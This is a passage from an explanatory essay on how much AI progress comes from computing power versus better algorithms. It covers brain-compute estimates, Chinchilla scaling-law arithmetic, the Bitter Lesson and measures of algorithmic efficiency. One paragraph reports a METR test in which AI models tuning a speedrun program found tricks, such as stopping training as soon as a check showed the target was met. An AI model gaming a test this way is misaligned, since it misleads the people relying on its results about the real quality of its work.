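Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, objected that speed is only one necessary condition and that a machine also needs the right structure. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only about a thousand times smaller than a person's, while he estimated that AI researchers had been short of computing power by a factor of a hundred million. The comparison suggests that size is necessary, but it doesn't show that size is enough. Elephants lack human intelligence even though their brains are about three times as large as ours.

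### How much calculation a brain does

Moravec's estimate rose a hundredfold. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that in the 1970s he compared switching operations in brains and circuits and arrived at 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by neuron count and got 10<sup>13</sup>. He later scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, which gave his 1998 estimate of 10<sup>14</sup>.

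Anders Sandberg, who also commented on the 1998 paper, doubted that the retina was a fair sample of the brain, since evolution has highly optimised it for one task. He estimated that groups of neurons in the cortex exchange roughly 10<sup>16</sup> signals a second. Moravec thought that an estimate based on the retina could be too high or too low. The retina has to be thin and transparent, so it may pack in more calculation than other tissue, or the rest of the brain may be better designed because it doesn't have this constraint.

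The most thorough later study is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts. He gave most weight to estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it does, which gave a plausible range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. He gave less weight to Moravec's method of scaling up from the retina, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. He derived an upper limit from the brain's energy use and Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

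Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10<sup>21</sup>. He warns that none of these methods gives the minimum, since the most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's. The methods also leave out memory. One researcher who simulated a brain did not have enough memory to store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every step.

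Estimates for copying a brain in detail are far higher. Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, cites three by Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation of neurons firing would take 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, one that included their electrical behaviour would take 10<sup>22</sup>, and one that included their chemistry would take 10<sup>25</sup>. These figures differ from Moravec's mainly because they assume a different kind of program. Nobody can say how much computing power is enough for intelligence without specifying the software.

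### What happened when the hardware arrived

If hardware mattered far more than software, something dramatic should have happened once computers passed the threshold. Grace noticed that, by Moravec's estimate, they already had. In 2015 a brain's worth of computing cost about $3 an hour, much less than most people's wages in rich countries, yet no machine could replace a person. She pointed out that passing the true threshold without incident would rule out the view that hardware is overwhelmingly important. But nobody knew whether Moravec's threshold was the true one, and if matching the brain required the most detailed simulation, the same hour would have cost a trillion dollars.

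Moravec's better defence was that running an intelligent program takes far less compute than producing one. He wrote in 1998 that big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would train programs that cheap robots could then run. Carlsmith gives a more extreme example, an image-recognition network whose training took about a billion times as much calculation as classifying one image.

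A brain also has to learn, but it seems to need less computation to do so. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, Carlsmith's central figure, a brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations by the age of 30. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many. On the highest figure in his plausible range, the ratio is only about five. Either way, the amount of computation a brain does in a lifetime has not been enough for today's training methods, though this count leaves out the head start that evolution gave the brain.

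Moravec's date for the hardware looks roughly right. In 2020 a chip that could perform about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second cost around $10,000, ten times his target price. He thought a crash project would take at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and he wrongly expected that nobody would see enough need for it. Companies now spend about $500 million on compute for a single leading training run, according to Bengio and colleagues.

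He also expected machines to master theorem-proving and chess well before movement and hand-eye coordination, and this has largely happened. By early 2026 leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, while the models that control robots still handled unusual object shapes and unexpected events poorly.

Later forecasters tried to include the computation needed for training. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, used several comparisons with biology to estimate how much training compute a human-level system might need. One used the brain's computing power, and another used the total computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history. She then estimated when a developer could afford each amount. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her result as a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50%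 by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky objected that brains and machines use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses is a poor basis for estimating how much a machine would need. He compared this with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody could have predicted when intelligent machines would arrive by asking when a computer could draw 20 watts. He also expected researchers to find a fundamentally new method that would make such estimates irrelevant.

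Yudkowsky's objection applies to every comparison Cotra used, so it is strong against any single date but weaker against the broader idea that more compute brings the date closer. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that AI improved largely through giant data centres, as Cotra assumed, and that no new method of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared. Yet her middle date of the 2050s now seems about twenty years too late. That estimate compares her forecast with newer ones, since nobody can yet check it against the real date.

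The largest error in Cotra's forecast, which was built around hardware, was its assumption about algorithms. She assumed that better algorithms would make each unit of compute about 1.3 times as useful every year, while later data from Epoch AI suggested a factor of 3. Over five years, the first rate compounds to a 3.7-fold gain and the second to a 243-fold gain. She had predicted spending and chip prices fairly well. When a reviewer put Epoch's figures into an updated version of her model, the forecast date moved to 2030.

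### The Chinchilla formula

Supporters of the hardware view can argue that more compute reliably improves models, whatever the starting point, without having to name a threshold. Experiments with language models support this claim much more directly than any comparison with the brain does.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models that differed in size and in the amount of text they learned from. The models had from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (another name for weights), and the training texts ran from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The researchers then fitted a formula to the results. Such a formula is called a scaling law, and this one is known as the Chinchilla law, after a model they built to test it:

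L(N, D) = E + A ÷ N<sup>α</sup> + B ÷ D<sup>β</sup>.

- L is the loss, which measures the model's error in predicting the next token. It is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that really comes next.
- E is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A ÷ N<sup>α</sup> is the extra error from having only N parameters.
- B ÷ D<sup>β</sup> is the extra error from training on only D tokens.

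The researchers estimated the constants A, B, α and β from the data. The last two terms make up the reducible error, which falls as the model and its training text grow. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at about the same rate.

Chinchilla itself had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. With the constants from a later re-analysis (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658), the formula gives

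L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739.

To halve the term for size, a developer has to multiply the number of parameters by 2<sup>1/α</sup>, or about 7.3. To halve the term for data, the developer has to multiply the number of tokens by 2<sup>1/β</sup>, or about 6.7. The new model would have about 514 billion parameters and be trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, which takes 49 times as much compute.

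Using 49 times the compute would lower the total loss only from 1.974 to 1.896. The geometric average of the probability assigned to the right next token is about 13.9% for Chinchilla, and would be 15.0% for the larger model and 16.2% for an ideal predictor. But loss does not measure ability, and a small fall in average error can include correcting a wrong step in a proof.

### Fifty times or ninety?

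Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, shows that if a developer always divides the budget in the best way, the reducible error is proportional to C<sup>−κ</sup>, where C is the training compute and κ = αβ ÷ (α + β). Halving this error takes 2<sup>1/κ</sup> times the compute. The exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues published, 0.34 and 0.28, give κ = 0.154 and a factor of 91. The re-analysis gives κ = 0.178 and a factor of 49.

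Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did this re-analysis without the original data. They took 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and found that the original formula fitted these points badly. The original paper had rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D is in the billions. With the unrounded exponents, the factor is 88. The program that searched for the best constants had also stopped too early, as the original researchers later confirmed.

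There are two good reasons to trust the newer figure. First, the corrected constants imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should learn from about 20 tokens per parameter, which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues chose based on two other methods of analysis. The original constants imply about 70. Second, the original paper reported a margin of error so narrow that achieving it would have required about 600,000 training runs.

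The factor of 49 is uncertain. It would be about 61 if both exponents were too high by one standard error, or about 40 if both were too low by the same amount. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how far the original results depended on details of the analysis, and confirmed the advice on how to divide a compute budget. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, is more cautious. It finds that choices in training, measurement and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to repeat the work.

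### How long can training runs keep growing?

The compute used in training runs is growing about fivefold a year, so it increases 49-fold in about two years and five months. Each year's growth removes about a quarter of the remaining reducible error. Diminishing returns therefore do not refute the hardware view as long as compute keeps growing exponentially.

At today's prices, a training run with 49 times the compute of a $500 million run would cost about $24 billion. Bengio and colleagues expect the next generation of models to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion each. They say that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030, equal to three years of fivefold annual growth, without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. They also say that the present trend would increase it about 3,000-fold, equal to five years of such growth. By the corrected formula, a 125-fold increase would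 cut reducible error by 58%, and a 3,000-fold increase would cut it by 76%.

Developers may run out of text before they run out of money. Bengio and colleagues put the amount of high-quality text on the public internet at about 10 trillion tokens. The model that halves Chinchilla's reducible error would need 9.3 trillion tokens, nearly all of that text. Halving the error again would take about 62 trillion. Video could supply a thousand trillion tokens or more, but a frame carries less meaning than a paragraph of text. Models can also generate their own training data in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Hoffmann and colleagues did not fit their formula to either kind of data, so its constants may not apply.

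Part of the growth in compute also comes from better engineering. Lu argues that the compute term in a scaling law, C, describes the calculation a model requires, not the energy and machinery used to carry it out. Suppose a developer has the same physical resources every year and wants to collect 49 times its first year's compute. If efficiency never improves, this takes another 48 years. By Lu's formula, it takes about eight years if efficiency doubles every two years, and about six if it doubles every 16 months. Lu's efficiency covers chips, number formats, algorithms and the coordination of many machines, so more compute in this sense can come from better software as well as from more hardware.

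Scaling laws have held from small research models to today's largest systems, according to Bengio and colleagues, but they remain observed patterns that could break down at larger scales. They also predict a technical score rather than what people will pay for. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as scaling laws predicted, which suggests that the extra training compute did not produce enough of what customers wanted.

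### Compute spent while answering

The Chinchilla formula covers only training compute. Larger models also cost more to run, so a developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained on more text than is optimal under the formula.

Since late 2024, reasoning models have made inference compute important too. Bengio and colleagues cite tests of one such model, s1, which did substantially better on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions when it had more compute for each answer. On ARC-AGI-1, o3 failed roughly half as many tasks when it used 172 times the inference compute. As with training, a modest-looking gain took a very large multiple of compute, although the two multiples are not directly comparable because failed puzzles and prediction error are different quantities.

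The owner of a finished model can make it more capable by buying more computing time to run it, which also supports the hardware view. But Bengio and colleagues note that most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, and that experts disagree about whether the gains extend further. Lu points out that researchers have not agreed on a formula for inference compute either.

Extra inference compute also helps only if the model can use it. For example, language models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people told them to work step by step. Writing out the steps takes more compute, but someone first had to discover that the instruction worked. Developers have since taken this further by training reasoning models to produce useful intermediate steps. Astral Codex Ten describes this new way of using compute as one of only two clear breaks in the trends of AI progress,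 the other being the faster growth of training runs from about 2010.

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton drew a general conclusion from such cases in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of growing computation have far outperformed methods built on human knowledge of the problem. Researchers like to build in what they know about chess or speech. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a more general method overtakes theirs once computing is cheap enough. Sutton named search and learning as two kinds of method that keep improving with more computation.

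People often cite the essay in support of the hardware view, and it does give hardware a large role. The general methods would not have won without the long fall in the price of computing. But Sutton's claim is also about algorithms, because he recommends the ways of writing programs that gain most from extra computation. If every program gained equally from a faster machine, researchers would have no reason to prefer one kind to another.

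Generality is not enough either. Levin's search is extremely general, but a much faster machine hardly extends the range of problems it can solve. The methods that succeeded were general and also improved at a useful rate on machines people could afford.

Moravec described the same pattern in 1998. At 1 MIPS, he wrote, the best vision programs were finely hand-crafted. At 100 MIPS, programs could weigh many possibilities at once, and learning adjusted their settings better than programmers could. Programs that read printed text followed the same course. At the end of the 1980s, on 10-MIPS machines, they relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, some programs learned unusual typefaces from examples, and the best later ones learned everything that way. Neither kind of program was better on every machine, as one would expect from Russell and Subramanian's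 definition of the best program.

Sutton's examples are less clear-cut than his conclusion. Deep Blue won mainly through speed, but its builders also gave it a large database of openings and endgames and tuned its scoring of positions with grandmasters' help. Moravec credits the rise of computer chess to a ten-million-fold increase in the move sequences machines could explore, along with "a handful of good ideas". The history of computer chess supports a preference for methods that use computation well, but it doesn't show that the ideas were unimportant.

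### What a scaling law holds fixed

The same qualification applies to scaling laws. Hoffmann and colleagues varied the size of their models and the amount of training text. They relied on earlier work for other choices that they say matter, including the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the number of examples it processes at a time, and the ratio of a network's width to its depth. All of their main models were Transformers trained on similar text. Their formula therefore describes what more compute achieves with one method.

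A different method can have different constants. Even the advice on dividing a compute budget had changed since an earlier scaling law by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. Besiroglu and colleagues mention evidence that data quality matters too, because better text lowers the optimal number of tokens per parameter.

To find out whether compute matters more than method, researchers would also have to vary the method and see how much the error changed.

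The small exponent that makes compute look powerful over many orders of magnitude also makes improvements in method valuable. By the corrected formula, a change that cut reducible error by 10% at the same compute would have the same effect as using 1.8 times the compute. Halving the error would have the same effect as using 49 times the compute, an increase that would take more than two years at the present rate of growth. The formula doesn't predict how often researchers will find such changes.

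## How progress in algorithms is measured

Researchers usually measure a better method by how much compute it saves. A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the compute the old method needs to train a model to a certain level of performance, divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same level. If the old method takes 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP) and the new one takes 10<sup>23</sup>, the gain is 10.

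A training run's effective compute is its physical compute multiplied by this gain. If a developer uses 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP with the new method, the effective compute is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the amount the old method would need to perform as well. But this is a prediction, because the tenfold gain was measured at a lower level of performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat the gain as a function, f(C), that can change with the amount of compute.

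An improvement in an algorithm can be measured in compute only if more compute could have produced the same result. In Russell and Subramanian's deadline example, no increase in speed could raise the quick procedure's score to the slow procedure's best, so no finite increase in compute is equivalent to the improvement.

### Swapping programs and computers

The most direct way to separate software from hardware is to run new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones. In *Measuring Hardware Overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke estimated that Stockfish, one of the best modern chess programs, could run on a 100-megahertz 486, a desktop processor from 1994, and still play about as well as Deep Blue.

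Moravec estimated that Deep Blue was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at 3 million MIPS. A 486 of that kind runs at about 70 MIPS, so Stockfish needs roughly a forty-thousandth of the computing power that Deep Blue had. Hippke found only about a hundredfold gain over older programs for ordinary computers. The size of the gain depends on which old method is used for comparison, and Deep Blue makes it look larger because its special chips could search huge numbers of positions without choosing them very carefully.

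A complete swap has four combinations. These ratings are invented for illustration:

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2,400 | 2,800 |
| New program | 2,900 | 3,500 |

The total improvement is 1,100 points. The new program adds 500 points on the old computer, or 45% of the total, and 700 on the new computer, or 64%. Both calculations are correct, because the new program gains more from a fast machine than the old program does. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the combination, and there is no rule for assigning that part to the software or the hardware.

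Swap tests also leave out the compute that people used to find the new program. Volunteers test proposed changes to Stockfish by having their computers play thousands of games, which would have taken far too long on 1994 machines. Hippke's result suggests that a 486 could run a program as good as Deep Blue, but not that anyone with only 486s could have written it.

Linear programming allows a similar comparison. Companies use it to find, for example, the cheapest way to supply a set of shops from several warehouses. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Thorsten Koch and colleagues compared old and new programs. Hardware had become about 20 times faster and better algorithms had made the programs another nine times faster, for a combined speedup of about 180 times. For problems in which some answers must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send,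 better algorithms had made the programs about 50 times faster. Koch and colleagues warn that these averages understate the progress in software, because the old programs could not solve some of today's easy problems in any reasonable time.

### Reaching an old result with less training

In machine learning, researchers more often choose a past result and measure how much less training it now takes to reproduce it. A well-known early example uses AlexNet, a neural network that set a new standard in image recognition in 2012. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that developers in 2019 could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training compute, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Hernandez and Brown counted operations, so faster or cheaper chips do not affect their result.

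*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger figure for language models. It reports that the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The paper gives no source for the number, which probably comes from Parker Whitfill, one of its authors. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, reports that Whitfill estimated a 707-fold speed-up on fixed hardware.

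The 700-fold figure therefore excludes improvements in chips but includes methods that get more operations per second from the same chip. Examples are shorter number formats and FlashAttention, which reduces the traffic between a chip's processors and its memory. These methods save time without reducing the number of operations, yet Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency by the compute that training requires. According to METR, Whitfill's analysis gives a gain of 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year when he counts only operations. Over seven years, that is a 27- to 41-fold gain, far less than 700-fold.

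Much of the evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024. Contestants train a model of about 124 million parameters to a set prediction error on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They must all use the same collection of text but may change the rest of the training recipe. By March 2026, 36 people had set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

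In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach estimates that nearly all of this speed-up came from using fewer operations. Better use of the chips contributed a factor of only about 1.1, perhaps because the contest's starting program already included the main methods for using them efficiently.

The yearly rate depends on the start date. The contest produced a 31-fold gain in less than two years, which is more than sixfold a year. But it started from a copy of GPT-2's 2019 design, so Gundlach spreads the gain over seven years and gets about 1.6-fold a year.

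Gundlach also examined the cost in dollars. Training the largest version of GPT-2 cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and in 2024 the researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced it for $672, a fall of up to 75-fold. Gundlach attributes a factor of about ten to cheaper chips and about three to fewer operations, which leaves a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 for better use of the chips. He warns that the prices and the amount of training are uncertain enough for this last factor to be anything from negligible to fairly large.

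Whitfill's figures leave a factor of roughly 20 for the same kind of improvement. Part of the difference may come from how Gundlach and Whitfill classify gains from using shorter numbers. Gundlach divides by the price of a chip's peak speed, which depends on the number formats the chip supports, so these gains can count as hardware in his calculation and as software in Whitfill's.

A fixed target also encourages people to tune a program to it. METR (2026) set six AI models to work on one of the contest's record programs and spent up to $10,000 on each run. Two, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared on retesting. Others found tricks such as stopping the training the first time a check showed that the program had reached the target. The contest's maintainer rejected some of their changes as too brittle.

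Developers have adopted Muon, an optimiser that a contestant invented, for models much larger than the contest's, including Kimi K2. Gundlach also reports that the contest's gains look similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger in the smaller model. Leading models are far bigger than either, so this result is limited evidence about them.

### Statistics from many models

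A fixed target uses only the models that happen to reach it. Regression can use every model for which somebody knows the date, the performance and roughly how much compute the training took. In a simple version, the researcher fits the formula

score = a + b × log<sub>10</sub>(compute) + c × year.

Here b is the number of points gained from ten times the compute, and c is the number gained in one year if compute stays the same. A year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10<sup>c/b</sup>. If b is 10 and c is 5, that is a factor of about 3.2.

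Compute has grown over time, which makes it hard to separate b, the points gained from each tenfold increase in compute, from c, the points gained each year from better software. Suppose the leading models improve by 12 points a year while their compute grows fivefold. If b is 10, compute explains 7 of those points and software explains the other 5, which is equivalent to about a 3-fold increase in compute each year. If b is 15, compute explains 10.5 points, and the software gain is equivalent to only about a 1.3-fold increase. If b is 6, the software gain is equivalent to about a 20-fold increase. All three values fit the trend equally well, so the estimate depends on the few models that used unusually large or small amounts of compute for their date.

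In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues applied a more elaborate regression to hundreds of language models. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Ho's team found a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. This averages about 2.5-fold a year, a little below the threefold rate that people usually quote from the study.

Ho has since described a serious weakness in this work, which is that the regression assumes all developers have equally good software at any given time. If those with the largest computers also have the best methods, the regression may attribute improvements to compute that came from the methods. According to Epoch AI, where Ho works, Whitfill argues that such errors could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

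Performance is another source of uncertainty. Most tests are useful for only a few years, because early models score close to zero and later ones score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. Their formula is

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. It gives 50% when capability equals difficulty.

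WinoGrande, a test of common sense, sets the scale's zero point and has an α of 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on that test. On a harder test, the two models' scores would be further apart. Researchers can therefore compare models that were never given the same test.

With this scale, Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with an interval from 1 to 50. A factor of 1 would mean that software did not improve. They also assume that one number can describe a model's abilities. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a programming test and worse on one that uses images, so a different mix of tests could change the estimated gain.

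### What a given performance costs to buy

Prices are easier to observe than training compute, which companies often keep secret. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and others, tracked how quickly the price of a given level of performance falls. To limit the effect of changing profit margins, they used only open models, which any company can download and sell access to. They divided the fall in price by the fall in hardware prices to isolate the gain from algorithms. For example, if the price of a given score fell 4.2-fold in a year and hardware prices fell 1.4-fold, they would credit algorithms with a threefold gain. They estimated that the gain from algorithms was around threefold a year.

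*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two similar estimates. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI's figure is for the compute used to train a model, while the figure in *The Price of Progress* is for the price of using one.

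Training a smaller model for longer can lower the price of use without any better method. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with half of Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters would reach the same prediction error if it were trained on about 2.6 times as much text. It would take about 30% more compute to train but cost roughly half as much to run. Efficiency would therefore double by the price method but fall if measured by training compute. The falling cost of ARC-AGI tasks is just as hard to interpret.

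### Catching up and moving ahead

Some of the highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. The estimate combines Epoch AI's figures for training compute with scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. MIRI's researcher selected the models that reached some level of capability with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to them.

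Epoch AI warns that such lines are often based on only a handful of models. Some have given absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold gain per year. Even if MIRI's estimate were perfectly accurate, it would not measure progress at the frontier.

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to repeat an existing result. Frontier progress is the improvement in what the best developers get from their largest training runs. Suppose a leading model takes $500 million of compute to train. At MIRI's rates, someone could match it a year later for between $8 million and $31 million. At a threefold annual rate, matching it would cost $167 million. A 60-fold rate of catch-up progress does not imply that the leading developer's next $500 million will buy what $30 billion would have bought with the old methods.

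The two rates would be equal if a new method saved the same proportion of compute at every level of performance. Catching up is probably faster, because followers know that the result is possible, can adjust their training to a known target, and can copy published methods. The first model to reach a level may also have used much more compute than it needed.

Records from the NanoGPT speedrun contest give a rough idea of how much copying helps. METR sorted them by where the main idea came from. Techniques copied directly from papers or software libraries produced a 6.7-fold speed-up, adaptations of existing work produced 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the contest produced 1.6-fold. These factors multiply to almost the whole speed-up. The invented ideas alone produced a speed-up of about 1.3-fold a year, compared with more than sixfold for everything together. METR later estimated that original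 changes took about eight times as much effort as copied ones for each 1% gain in speed, but an AI model made the effort estimates and METR considers them very uncertain.

Followers can also learn from the leading model. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Counting only the student's training, that is about a 33-fold gain in efficiency. But training both models took 103% of the compute used for the teacher alone. A developer trying to build the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to imitate.

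Catch-up progress still matters in its own right. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers an international agreement that would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute. To keep a given capability out of reach, governments would have to lower the limit as algorithms improved. He cites estimates of this improvement ranging from 3- to 60-fold a year. Over two years, the limit would have to fall by a factor of 9 under the lowest estimate and 3,600 under the highest.

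### The rates side by side

The table converts the main estimates to yearly rates. Where the original gives only a total, the rate assumes steady progress.

| Estimate | Period | Target | What stays fixed, or what the calculation removes | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | The same problems | Hardware | 1.1-fold |
| Image recognition, Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy | Hardware, by counting operations | 1.7-fold |
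| Speedrun operations, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 2019–2026 | GPT-2's prediction error | Hardware, text and model size | 1.6-fold |
| The same, with better use of data | 2019–2026 | GPT-2's performance | Hardware | 2.2-fold |
| Training time, Cunningham and colleagues | 2019–2026 | GPT-2's prediction error | Hardware | 2.6-fold |
| Regression, Ho and colleagues in 2024 | 2012–2023 | Prediction error | Growth in compute | About 3-fold |
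| Experiments, Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Prediction error | Hardware and text | 1.5-fold at small scale, 2.5-fold at the largest |
| Combined tests, Ho and colleagues | Up to 2025 | A level on the combined scale | Growth in compute | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Prices, *The Price of Progress* | Up to 2025 | A given test performance | Hardware prices | About 3-fold |
| Best guess, Epoch AI | Recent | A given capability | Compute, including later stages of training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
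| Catch-up, MIRI | 2023–2025 | Any level already reached | The level of capability | 16- to 60-fold |

Compounded over five years, a gain of 1.6-fold a year comes to about 10-fold, while a gain of 10-fold a year comes to 100,000-fold. Training compute grows 5-fold a year, so software would matter far more than compute at the higher rate and much less at the lower one.

Later estimates tend to be higher. Progress may have sped up, but these estimates also cover more stages of training. Older studies mostly measured the main stage, in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's figures and Ho's latest guess include later stages, which have become much more important since reasoning models appeared. Developers have also published less about their training compute since 2024, so the data are least reliable for the newest models, which matter most for detecting a change in speed.

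Ho is somewhat more confident that the rate is fast because several methods give that result. However, the methods are not fully independent. MIRI's estimate and some of the others use training compute figures from the same organisation, so an error in those figures would affect all the estimates that use them.

### When better data counts as a better algorithm

Ho's best guess is that algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, but he finds this hard to reconcile with the changes in the models. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would have used compute about a million times more efficiently than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. DeepSeek-V3 has a better design, but both models are Transformers, and the differences between them do not seem large enough to explain such a gain.

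Better training data is one likely explanation, because most of the estimates in the table count data selection as software. Companies have replaced raw web pages with filtered text and with material generated by models for the tasks that customers care about. According to Epoch AI, the training data supplier Surge AI had revenue of over $1 billion. Better data reduces the compute that training requires, but whether this counts as progress in algorithms depends on the question. A new idea about how to learn would reduce compute for anyone, whereas good data has to be collected or produced for each subject.

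Karpathy's reproductions of GPT-2 suggest how much the choice of training data can matter. He matched the largest GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with fewer than 30 billion tokens of text selected for its educational value. OpenAI had probably used about 100 billion. To match the smallest GPT-2, he needed about a tenth of the original amount.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes much of this to how OpenAI used its text. OpenAI probably went through a smaller collection about ten times, while Karpathy used new text throughout. Gundlach thinks better text alone accounts for only a two- to fourfold saving. The educational text may also have resembled HellaSwag more closely than ordinary web pages do. If so, the saving would be smaller on other tests.

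In his calculation, including data raises the total gain since 2019 from about 30-fold to about 300-fold, and the yearly rate from 1.6 to 2.2. Data that one model writes for another also complicates the measurement, because studies of training compute usually leave out the inference compute used to write it.

Models also improve most on the tests that their developers care about. If a developer trains a model on material that closely resembles a test, the model's score rises with little extra compute, and the measured gain in efficiency is larger than the gain in ordinary use. Ho thinks this makes the high estimates only slightly less credible, because the models' abilities carry over to other tasks to some extent.

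Even an estimate without these problems might not describe a single steady rate of progress, because Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the gain they could explain to two changes that help more as compute increases.

### Capacity that nobody was using

When a later program does more on the same machine, the machine must have had capacity that earlier programs did not use. People sometimes call this unused capacity a hardware overhang. If Hippke is right, ordinary desktop computers could have played chess at Deep Blue's level three years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. In chess, at least, McCarthy's claim about old computers seems to have been correct.

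In a more recent example, Epoch AI compares two OpenAI language models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. Training them took about the same amount of compute, but the newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The compute used to train GPT-3 was therefore enough for a much better model, but it is less clear whether anyone could have built that model in 2020. If its training relied on text generated by larger models, or on lessons from large experiments, developing it took much more compute than the final training run.

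Chips can also become free when a model finishes training. Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A cluster of 10,000 chips could therefore run over a thousand copies of a model that needs eight. If a better algorithm suddenly made such a model much more useful, its developer could use it on a large scale without waiting for new chips.

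Nobody can measure in advance how much more today's chips could do with better programs. The best existing program gives only a lower bound on what a machine can do, and each better program raises that bound. The 486 could have played chess as well in 1994 as it can now, but people learned this only after two more decades of work on chess programs, done on faster machines.

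## Why gains from better algorithms depend on scale

Ho's regression suggests that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the improvements responsible by putting older components back into a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Even with estimates from other papers added, the improvements they found accounted for less than a hundredth of the 22,000-fold gain. They argue that most of the gain comes from two changes that save little compute in a small training run but a great deal in a large one.

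### Small improvements, tested one at a time

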